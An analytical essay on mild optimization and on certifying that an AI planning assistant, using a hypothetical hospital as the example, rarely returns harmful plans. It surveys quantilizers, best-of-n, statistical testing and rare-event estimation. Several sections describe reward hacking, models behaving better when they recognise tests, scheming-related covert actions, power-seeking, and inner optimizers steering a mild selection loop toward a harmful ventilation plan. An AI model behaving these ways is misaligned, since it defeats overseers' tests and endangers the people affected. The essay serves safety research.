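Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a further problem with choosing randomly among high-scoring policies, where a policy is a complete rule for how to act in every state. If a faulty sensor reports a very high reward in one state, and there are many ways to reach that state, most of the highest-scoring policies may lead to it by different routes. A random choice among them then provides little protection. The density-ratio bound still holds, but it's useless because a large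 share of the base distribution already leads to the faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an agent that chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states. They present it for theoretical purposes only, since the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state.

Vanessa Kosoy, another theorist, found a version of quantilization for sequential decisions that limits how much time the system spends in each state. It compares two policies, the system's own and a trusted reference policy, and finds for every state the share of time that each spends there, with earlier times usually counting more. If D is the largest ratio between these shares, the system chooses the policy that maximizes

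average score − η × D,

where η is the price the designers put on departing from the reference policy. If the managers leave the isolation ward without ventilation during one hour in 10,000, a policy with D = 16 does so during at most 16 hours in 10,000, using the same weights for earlier and later hours. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find the best policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that the designers have a complete model of the environment.

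This version assumes that harm is a sum of penalties, one for each moment spent in a bad state. That is reasonable when each hour causes harm separately. But if infections spread only after ten hours without ventilation, the state has to include the number of hours without ventilation so far. The trading example is troubling because the designers don't know what kind of sequence could be harmful. The state therefore has to include the whole record of trades, which means 2 to the power of a million possible states at the end. Even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would take too long to run. The method therefore deals with repetition well if the designers know what kind of sequence could be harmful.

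### Early experiments

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues tested a simple quantilizing agent in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had a faulty observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles gave 0.1. The agent explored the grid, picked at random a tile whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns which actions lead to the most observed reward. After a million steps, the average true rewards over 100 runs were as follows.

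| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the faulty tile. The quantilizing agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs, as expected when a single random choice determines where it ends up.

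All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they allow the same tiles. In theory, choosing among those tiles with equal probability would earn about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results are close to these values with two and four goal tiles. They fall short with one, and at a threshold of 0.8 the agent earned only about a tenth of the expected amount. The program must have departed from the definition somehow in that case, and a certificate based on the definition would not have covered the departure.

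Everitt and colleagues also prove that if good states are common enough and a fraction f of the states are faulty, this kind of agent can choose a threshold that guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √f)², on a scale from 0 to 1. If one state in 1,000 is faulty, the guaranteed average is about 0.94. The proof assumes that for every reward level r, at least a fraction 1 − r of the states have a true reward of at least r. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of at least one half. This is a generous assumption for most tasks.

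Carey used human demonstrations as the base distribution in three video-game-like tasks, each with a misleading score. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but its score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, an agent could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

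In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the score exploited it and did badly by the true measure. Quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring demonstrations, did better than the maximizers, but mostly did not improve on agents that imitated all the demonstrations. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q were not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was Pinball, the only task where Taylor's assumptions held, so the guarantee did not predict where quantilization would help.

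A shortage of data may explain part of this. The top 1% of demonstrations came to about 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little for training a network. Carey's agents were also trained networks that approximated a quantilizer, with no outer loop to enforce the bound at run time. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether mild selection is useful than about a guarantee by construction. Bakshi and Bose tested mild selection more recently on a robot arm, where gentle search with a learned scorer did beat both plain imitation and hard search.

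### When imitation or maximization does better

Taylor's theorems assume that the score never underrates a plan, and Carey works out what happens without this assumption. Suppose that plans can be much better than their scores but never more than 5 points worse. A maximizer that finds a plan with a score of 18 is guaranteed a true value of at least 13, so there is no reason to optimize less strongly. In this case, either maximizing or imitating the base distribution gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, and quantilizing never does.

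If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other rule must return some plan more often than the base distribution does and another plan less often. An adversary can give the first plan an enormous hidden harm and the second an enormous hidden benefit, so that the two cancel under the base distribution but not under the new rule. MIRI also lists situations like this, where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad, among those that quantilizers handle poorly.

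The hospital could easily run into this problem. Suppose one in ten of the managers' plans includes a test of the emergency generators, which burns fuel and earns no credit from the scorer. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 might never return such a plan. The bound on the density ratio limits how much selection can raise a plan's probability, but any plan below the cutoff still gets zero probability, however much good it would have done.

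This is a serious objection to the claim that a quantilizer's plans will be better overall than the managers' own, but it does not affect the narrower claim that the assistant returns a harmful plan at most 16 times in 10,000. The narrower claim is only about how often the assistant returns harmful plans, and the counting argument for it holds whether or not the score underrates other plans. The hospital can make this claim and protect the generator tests separately, for example by requiring them in every plan.

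### A maximizer with four bits of output

Another critic considers quantilizers a failure because they are nearly equivalent to a perfect maximizer that may output only a few bits, which safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory. Sampling from the top sixteenth corresponds to four bits, since 2⁴ = 16. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies of at most n bits, so the best one makes up more than 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the total, and a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ over those strategies must return it or one equally good. A maximizer can also match a quantilizer by choosing from a fixed list of randomly generated strategies. About one in 2ⁿ of these is in the top 1/2ⁿ, so the maximizer needs only about n bits, plus a constant, to give the list position of a strategy as good as the quantilizer's.

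The two systems are equivalent in how well they score, but the danger depends on what the bits select from. Best-of-16 is itself a maximizer with four bits of output, because it finds the highest-scoring of 16 plans and outputs that plan's number. It remains mild because the plans come from the sampler, which generates new ones for each request. If the list were fixed and its highest-scoring plan were harmful, the maximizer would return that plan every time.

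The bits could also encode a program in a powerful language, where a short string might start an unrestricted optimizer. A quantilizer over such strings would be dangerous too, since these short programs would make up a noticeable share of its base distribution. The critic is right about base distributions that treat short programs as ordinary options. A distribution over plans like those hospital managers write is different, because brevity alone doesn't make a plan likely.

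### Power-seeking under a uniform base distribution

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that power-seeking is a danger with other decision-makers as well as maximizers. By power they mean, roughly, a position from which many different goals are still achievable. One of their examples is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. For every assignment of utilities that makes death the best ending, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's produces two others that make survival best. So a maximizer keeps Pac-Man alive under most assignments, because he survives in two of the three endings.

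They call a decision rule retargetable if changing its goal in this way can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. They prove that retargetable rules favor the larger set for most goals. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution is retargetable. With q = 1/2 and three equally likely endings, it picks the best ending with probability 2/3 and the second best with probability 1/3. Pac-Man is then more likely to survive than die in four of the six possible rankings of the endings, all but the two that put death first. For most of the goals it might have, a capable system would be led by the same tendency to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

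In this example, the base distribution already favors survival. Averaged over the six rankings, the quantilizer chooses death a third of the time, as a random choice would. The argument depends on the base distribution being uniform, because swapping the utilities of two outcomes swaps their probabilities of being chosen only if the base distribution makes them equally likely. If power-seeking plans are rare under the base distribution, the density ratio limits how often the quantilizer chooses them, as it does for plans that create a maximizer, whatever goal the designers pick.

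A base distribution that imitates people will still contain power-seeking that people consider normal, such as requests for a larger budget or more authority over other departments, and such behavior may not be rare.

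## The case for judging the whole system by its behavior

The bounds on best-of-n and quantilizers multiply the sampler's rate of harmful plans, which has to be supplied separately. If the hospital's sampler writes a harmful plan once in 10,000 draws, best-of-16 returns one at most 16 times in 10,000 requests, but nothing in the program shows that the sampler's rate is right. Testers would rather examine the finished assistant, because harm comes from the plans it returns, whichever part went wrong. A test runs the sampler, the scorer and the outer loop together, including any bugs that no proof covers.

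Experiments on mild optimizers have already revealed failures of this kind. Bakshi and Bose's scorer passed its accuracy check, and only runs of the whole robot arm exposed its errors. Running Everitt and colleagues' quantilizing agent also showed that it departed from its definition.

Testers also don't need a theory of optimization. If the claim is that the assistant returns a harmful plan at most once in 1,000 requests, anyone who can recognize a harmful plan can check it.

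### From clean trials to a limit on the failure rate

To build such a certificate, a tester specifies where the test requests come from, what counts as a failure and who judges the results. The tester also fixes the number of trials before running them, then counts the failures.

Suppose the assistant fails with probability p on each independent trial. All m trials succeed with probability (1 − p)^m. If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck, so the tester finds the p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

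(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ ln 20 / m ≈ 3/m.

With no failures in m trials, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/m. This means that if the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. A limit of 1 in 100 takes 300 clean trials, 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000, and 1 in a million takes three million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/m.

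Retesting after failures weakens the claim. Suppose a developer changes the assistant after every failed test and retests it, but every version still does harm slightly more than once in 10,000 requests. Each version has nearly a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. By the fourteenth or fifteenth version, the chance that at least one has passed exceeds 50%. The certificate should therefore list the earlier attempts.

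### Why final choices cannot show that a system satisfices

A tester may also want evidence that the assistant stops at a good enough plan, since a system that does might stay safe on untested requests. Economists have looked for the same evidence in people and found that a record of final choices can't provide it.

An auditor who sees only which plan the assistant returned from each set of options may be unable to tell satisficing from maximizing. A satisficing assistant that always examines plans in the same order returns the first one that passes, and a maximizer whose favorite plans happened to follow that order would return the same ones. If the order can change between requests, every record is consistent with satisficing, because all the plans might have passed and the assistant might have seen the returned one first. In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean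 (2017) concludes that choices alone cannot test the model.

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, got around this by recording the search as well as the choice. Their subjects chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. Subjects could change their selection at any time during two minutes. The experimenters paid them whatever they had selected at a random moment, which the subjects learned only afterward. Subjects therefore had a reason to always select the best amount they had found so far, and the sequence of selections recorded the progress of their search. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, give the exact conditions under which such a sequence could come from examining options one at a time and stopping once one reaches a fixed level.

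If people satisfice, each new selection should be worth at least as much as the last, and the search should end once a selection exceeds the person's level. Of 76 subjects, 68 met the first condition more consistently than 95% of simulated subjects who switched at random. Caplin and colleagues then estimated one stopping level for each kind of problem. These levels correctly described about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated, compared with 50% for arbitrary stopping. The data were also evidence against a rival rule, under which people search for a fixed time and take the best option found. Subjects who found a valuable option right away soon stopped searching, while those who switched most often took much longer.

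The log of a threshold loop is a record of this kind. Dean lists two predictions for cases where the whole search is visible. The chosen option should be the last one examined, unless the search covered everything, and the value of the best option so far should predict whether the search continues. An auditor can check both in the hospital's log. But the log contains only the loop's own draws, and the sampler might compare a hundred plans internally before it writes one. Caplin and colleagues' data had a similar gap, because an option that a subject examined but never selected was not recorded.

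Stopping at a fixed level, as Simon's house seller does, is also consistent with optimizing. In Caplin and colleagues' model, a person who maximizes expected winnings minus the effort of searching does the same. To test whether their subjects were optimizing or following a rule of thumb, Caplin and colleagues looked at what happened when the incentives changed. Under the random payment rule, later search is less and less likely to affect the payment, so an optimizer would accept lower amounts as the two minutes ran down. They found no sign of this, which suggests that the subjects were following a rule of thumb.

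AI testers could borrow this method by making further search require fewer resources, or increasing its rewards, and checking whether the system searches longer. A system that does would be mild only while search requires many resources. Testers should also vary the number of options. When the options were simple sums, the estimated stopping level rose from about $9.50 with 10 options to $15.50 with 40, although the optimizing model predicts the same level for both. A system may therefore accept an outcome in a small test that it would reject in a larger environment.

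### Options that the tests never offer

Two systems can behave the same way on every test and still differ on options that no test offered. For example, a second assistant might behave exactly like the first, except that it minimizes the energy bill by any available means whenever a request gives it direct access to the building's controls. If no test request includes that access, the two assistants have identical test records.

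Testers have a good reply to part of this. If real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, 30,000 trials without harm limit the share of requests on which the second assistant does harm to 1 in 10,000. The tester doesn't have to think of the dangerous request in advance. This reply fails if the hospital later connects the assistant to the building's controls, because requests with that access are then no longer rare, or if even one harmful plan would be intolerable.

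Even small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how often a model answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat safety training, and estimated how often several small models would answer harmfully. On Llama-3.1-8B, one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm rate of about 1 in 8 million, while a rewording with much the same meaning had a rate of 28%. Testing the first wording any number of times without a harmful answer would have provided very little evidence about the second.

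The obvious remedy is to test on real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count the misbehavior in these replies to forecast its rate after release. Once the new model is in use, the same graders check the forecast against real traffic.

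Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the method's average error was no lower than that of assuming nothing would change from the previous model, so one of the preregistered hypotheses failed.

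The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, so it is close to what we would have to predict to certify mildness. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that don't behave as they do in production. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. That makes the problem look fixable for chat, but it will be harder to fix for an assistant that acts on a building, because the building must be simulated too.

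### Failures too rare for ordinary sampling

Testing with one answer per request can make a model look much safer than it is. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model answered each query once, always picking the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer.

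Counting failures in a sample cannot show how likely very rare failures are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that if a behavior's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n will almost always contain no cases, whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Researchers have since tried several ways to learn more from fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe copy, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the hospital's sampler writes the ventilation plan once in 10,000 draws, and the unsafe copy writes it once in five. Each appearance counts for 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a case. In 500 draws from the copy, the plan appears about 100 times, for a total of 0.05 cases.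 Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many draws.

The estimate is correct on average, but it isn't an upper limit. If the sampler also writes a second kind of harmful plan that the copy almost never writes, 500 draws will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying.

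Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from common failures to rare ones. For each test query, they measure the probability p that it produces the behavior, and convert it to a score of −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to many more queries. From 900 queries, they forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of settings, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution.

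Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate even smaller probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so a one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps, each with a probability of about one in ten. It often beat the best earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an earlier method that tends to overestimate did better, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that it may be better suited to audits of catastrophic risk. They worked with transformers of one to four layers and estimated probabilities only for the next token, which is much simpler than judging a hospital's energy plan.

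For now, these methods are better at exposing a bad sampler than at certifying a good one, because each can miss a kind of failure it wasn't set up to find. An estimate of 1 in 500 would be strong evidence against the hospital's figure of 1 in 10,000, while an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be weaker evidence for it.

### Models that recognize a test

Even many clean trials are weak evidence if the system behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two measures of it. Prompted awareness is how well a model can tell the two apart when asked, and unprompted awareness is how often it mentions being tested without being asked.

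Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured the first kind in 12 models. They showed each model transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Li and colleagues report that scores on a 2025 benchmark reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

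These numbers are somewhat noisy. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, all six rated the ones written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, so the choice of transcripts can change a model's score and even its rank. Asking directly also measures what a model can do, but the model may not think about tests when nobody asks. Still, the trend is unfavorable for testers. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that awareness grows with model size along a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and deployment prompts in all six models it examined.

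Whether a model recognizes a test matters for a certificate only if recognition changes its behavior, and several experiments suggest that it does. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), models judged the same strategic facts with and without a statement that the exercise tested their alignment. With the statement, every model became less hawkish and weighed the facts differently. The paper describes this as a reaction to being evaluated and doesn't claim that any model was being deceptive.

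Training can improve test results partly by making models more aware that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two OpenAI models against covert actions, and the rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Meanwhile, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. The researchers think this greater awareness probably caused part of the improvement. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a more direct experiment, which suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehavior, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, but most other results barely changed.

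The 3/m rule must be adjusted if the assistant behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognizes a share a of the tests and never fails on those, but fails with probability f whenever it believes that a request is real. Only (1 − a)m of the trials are then informative about f, so a clean record shows that f is at most 3/((1 − a)m). If the assistant recognizes 90% of the tests, 30,000 clean trials support a limit of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognizes all of them, they support no limit. An AUROC can't be substituted for a, because it measures how well a model ranks transcripts, not when the model would act on its suspicion.

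Testing can still work on a system that knows about testing, as long as the system can't tell tests from real use. A model that always suspects a test will behave as well in real use as it does in tests. Tests that use real requests come close to meeting this condition. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognizing an evaluation about as often in simulated deployment as in production, and much less often than in traditional tests.

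### Testing the sampler and letting arithmetic cover the loop

The two routes work well together because testing can bound the sampler's rate of harm, and the construction limits how much selection can raise it. Suppose the hospital draws 30,000 plans directly from the sampler, for requests like those it expects, and finds no harmful ones. The sampler's rate of harm is then at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Best-of-16 can raise the probability of harm by a factor of at most 16, so the finished assistant's rate is at most 0.16%, whatever scorer it uses.

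The hospital could also test the finished assistant to the same level. This takes about 1,900 clean runs, since 3/0.0016 = 1,875. Each run uses 16 draws from the sampler, so both tests need about 30,000 draws, but they differ in how many plans somebody has to judge.

| | Testing the sampler | Testing the finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the sampler | 30,000 | about 30,000 |
| Plans to judge | 30,000 | about 1,900 |
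| Limit on harm with best-of-16 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Limit after replacing the scorer | 0.16% | none until retested |
| Limit after changing to best-of-4 | 0.04% | none until retested |

Testing the finished assistant takes much less judging than testing the sampler if the scorer never changes. If the hospital retrains its scorer every month, then after about a year and a half the repeated tests will have taken more judging than the sampler test. The sampler test also covers scorers not yet built, including one that an attacker has altered.

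The weakness of the 0.16% limit is that it stays the same however good the scorer is. If the scorer learned to penalize plans that endanger patients, the assistant's real rate of harm might be far below 0.16%, and only tests of the whole system could show this. Those tests also check the arithmetic. A limit of 0.16% allows an average of about three harmful plans in 1,900 runs. At that rate, ten or more would occur in only about one in a thousand such tests, so a tester who saw ten should suspect a bug in the loop or a sampler that behaves differently inside the assistant.

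The combination works for any loop with a fixed limit on its density ratio, but not directly for a threshold loop with no cap on its attempts. Best-of-16 multiplies the probability of harm by at most 16 on every request, so the limit also holds for the average over requests. An uncapped threshold loop selects most strongly on requests where few plans pass. These may also be the requests where the sampler is most dangerous, and an average over all requests could hide this overlap.

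The first of the two remaining conditions is that the judge can recognize harm. If the judge notices only half of the harmful plans, the limit for best-of-16 doubles to 0.32%. If the judge never notices a certain kind of harm, the test places no limit on it. A judge can easily spot a plan to shut off the isolation ward's ventilation. But a plan to put air-handling unit 4 on standby from ten at night to six in the morning looks routine to anyone who doesn't know that unit 4 serves the isolation ward. Bakshi and Bose's robot arm had this problem when the same person trained the scorer and checked it.

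The other condition is that deployment resembles the test. The requests have to be similar, and the sampler has to write the same kinds of plans for them. If the sampler recognizes the test and writes safer plans there, the measured risk will be too low for deployment, and so will the figure obtained by multiplying it by 16.

Best-of-n offers a partial way around this, because it discards most of what the sampler writes. For each plan the hospital's assistant returns on a real request, it discards 15 others. The hospital can save these and have somebody judge a random sample drawn from all 16. This estimates the sampler's rate of harm from actual use, where there is no test for it to recognize. The hospital gets this evidence only after the assistant is in service, so people would have to review the returned plans in the meantime. The evidence also covers only the conditions the sampler has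 met so far, and a sampler with its own objective might behave differently when those conditions change.

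## How a learned component can optimize inside a mild loop

On a third view, neither reading the loop nor testing its outputs can settle whether a system is mild once its parts are trained networks. An auditor who reads the loop learns how it handles the plans it receives, but not how the sampler produced them. A tester learns only which plans the sampler wrote under the test conditions. If the sampler was searching for the plan that does best on some objective, its plans can change abruptly when a new building offers new options, and neither the auditor nor the tester would have had any warning.

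### Being optimized and optimizing

Training searches for network parameters that score well, so every trained network is a product of optimization, but the finished network need not optimize anything itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares a network that doesn't optimize to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle only because a person searched for a shape that would. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A trained network that does this is an inner optimizer. Its objective is whatever training happened to produce, and programmers don't specify it directly.

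By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, not its outputs. Suppose two samplers both recommend LED lamps for a hospital with old lighting. One has learned a rule to recommend new lamps wherever the lighting is old. The other lists fifty possible changes, estimates what each would save, and recommends the one that saves the most. They may give the same answers for every building in the tests. But in a hospital with remote controls for its ventilation, the first sampler still recommends new lamps, while the second may find that switching off the isolation ward's ventilation saves more.

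Training adjusts a network according to its results, so it can't distinguish between inner objectives that lead to the same results. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors, or for red things. If the doors in a later maze are blue, a network that looks for red things will still navigate skilfully, but to the wrong object. The hospital's sampler might likewise have learned to look for plans that lower the meter reading. In its training examples, those plans always used less electricity, but wiring the laundry around the meter would also lower the reading.

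A network can also reach extreme results without searching in this sense. Abram Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that the definition leaves out control processes, which steer toward a result without comparing a set of options. A thermostat is a simple example, and some control processes are much more powerful. An inspector who looked inside the sampler only for a list of candidates and a scoring step could miss a component that pushes the energy bill down as hard as a search would.

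### When training favors an inner search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. They argue that reaching a given level of performance takes a minimum number of bits. Training can supply them in advance, as finely tuned rules, or the network can supply them by searching while it runs.

Their toy model has N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behavior. Training supplies P bits in total. It takes f(x) of these to produce a network that can search with x bits, and training spreads the rest over rules for the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

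(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimization, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

Suppose that each extra bit of search takes 100 bits of training. If there are only 10 kinds of building, those 100 bits could instead provide 10 bits' worth of rules for each kind, far more than the one bit from search. With 1,000 kinds, they would provide only a tenth of a bit for each, while search would still provide a full bit for whichever building comes up. The model exaggerates the advantage of search by assuming that no rule is useful in two kinds of building. A rule to use LED lamps, for example, would save electricity in almost every kind. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's simplifications are questionable.

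The hospital's sampler might also learn to search because training tends to favor simple solutions, and search is simple to describe. A general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one long maze. Imitating people could also lead the sampler to search. The managers who wrote the training plans were looking for savings, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behavior may require running something like human judgment. A network that can reason about optimizers can probably reuse the same machinery to optimize.

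They also suggest that building a strong search into the program by hand would leave a network less to gain from learning its own. A mild outer loop may leave the network more to gain if developers train the sampler on the results of the whole assistant, because the loop's weak selection leaves plenty of room for an inner search to improve those results.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered theoretical considerations rather than examples, and wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous inner optimizers. Researchers have since looked for search inside real networks, and their results bear on how likely inner optimizers are to arise.

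### Parts with goals of their own

Demski and Garrabrant consider the same problem in the design of a whole agent. An agent that builds houses may assign the stairs to a subsystem, which shouldn't improve the stairs at the expense of the house. But giving the subsystem the whole goal would create a second house-building agent inside the first. The agent has to give it a narrower goal, and the subsystem may then succeed by convincing the agent that the stairs are good instead of building good stairs.

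Designers may be able to avoid this in parts they write themselves. But at some point they no longer know how to divide a problem, and they have to search many possible solutions for one that works. If that search is powerful enough, the solution it finds may itself perform a search, with an objective that only resembles the original.

Demski and Garrabrant therefore want designs to have "robustness to relative scale", meaning that a design shouldn't depend on its parts being similarly powerful. Mild loops lack this property. Best-of-16 selects mildly from whatever the sampler produces, so a loop that was safe with a weak sampler may provide no protection with a strong one. A routine upgrade of the hospital's language model could replace a weak sampler with a strong one.

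Testing can't provide certainty about arbitrary code. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Some programs of any given length print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be sure of a program, a tester would have to run it for as long as the slowest of these takes to print 0, and that time grows with program length faster than any computable function. Restricting the programs to fast ones doesn't remove the problem, because a slightly longer program can still delay its 0 much further.

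This argument is about complete certainty in the worst case. The 3/m rule still holds for requests like the tested ones, but the argument is a reason against extending it to other conditions.

### Where the search can sit

A search does the most damage in the sampler. If the network compares many plans before it writes one, each of the 16 draws that reach the outer loop has already been selected over other plans, even if the draws are independent of each other.

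A learned component can also optimize through the order of its proposals, as the planner did when it listed its plans from highest predicted saving to lowest. Best-of-16 has a similar weakness if the sampler can see its earlier drafts. A sampler aiming to get the ventilation plan accepted could propose it once alongside 15 weak plans, and the loop would choose it every time. Testers who drew single plans in separate sessions might find nothing wrong.

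The sampler may instead learn to produce what the scorer favors. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), revising a prompt raised the pass rate on one of an automated judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Training on a scorer's ratings can build the same tendency into the network's weights. The search then happens during training, so the network doesn't have to search when a request arrives. A threshold loop's log would then understate the amount of selection, as it does when the sampler has been trained to imitate the loop's output.

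Wahi contrasts this with best-of-n, which can return only what the sampler already produces and needs enough draws to find a rare exploit. Training can make previously extremely unlikely behavior readily available on every request.

Scorers can search as well. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, an agent that estimates an action's value by searching a tree of possible later moves. A scorer built this way might rate each plan by the most the building could save afterward, and so give higher scores to plans that opened up the ventilation controls. If the sampler doesn't search, best-of-16 still limits the damage, because its bound holds for every scorer. An uncapped threshold loop has no such limit, and a loop that selects at every step has only a very loose one.

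### What happens to the bound

The rate of harm under best-of-16 is at most 16 times s, the sampler's rate of harm on a single draw, whatever happens inside the sampler. The hospital took s to be 1 in 10,000 because managers write harmful plans at that rate and the sampler learned from their plans. If the sampler runs a search of its own, the managers' rate is no longer a sound estimate of s.

Suppose the sampler privately generates m plans like the managers', then writes down the one with the highest predicted saving. If the harmful plans score highest, the sampler writes a harmless plan only when all m are harmless, so

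s = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^m.

When m is a million, the private list contains about 100 harmful plans on average. The chance that it contains none is about e^(−100), so harm is almost certain on every draw. The outer loop then chooses among 16 harmful plans, so even a perfect scorer could not find a harmless one. The upper bound on the rate of harm is now 16 times a number close to 1, which rules out nothing.

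Much smaller searches also break the guarantee. The table's last column assumes that the outer scorer and the inner search rank plans the same way.

| Plans compared inside the sampler | Inner selection (bits) | Harmful share of the sampler's draws | Harmful share after best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 1% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.5% | 80% |
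| 10,000 | 13.3 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In the bottom row, the inner search contributes about 20 bits of selection and the outer loop contributes 4. The loop's code is the same in every row, so an auditor who combined it with the old figure of 1 in 10,000 would calculate the same limit of 0.16% each time.

The predicted savings would again grow far more slowly than the risk. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This bound is 2.4 for the best of 16 and 5.3 for the best of a million.

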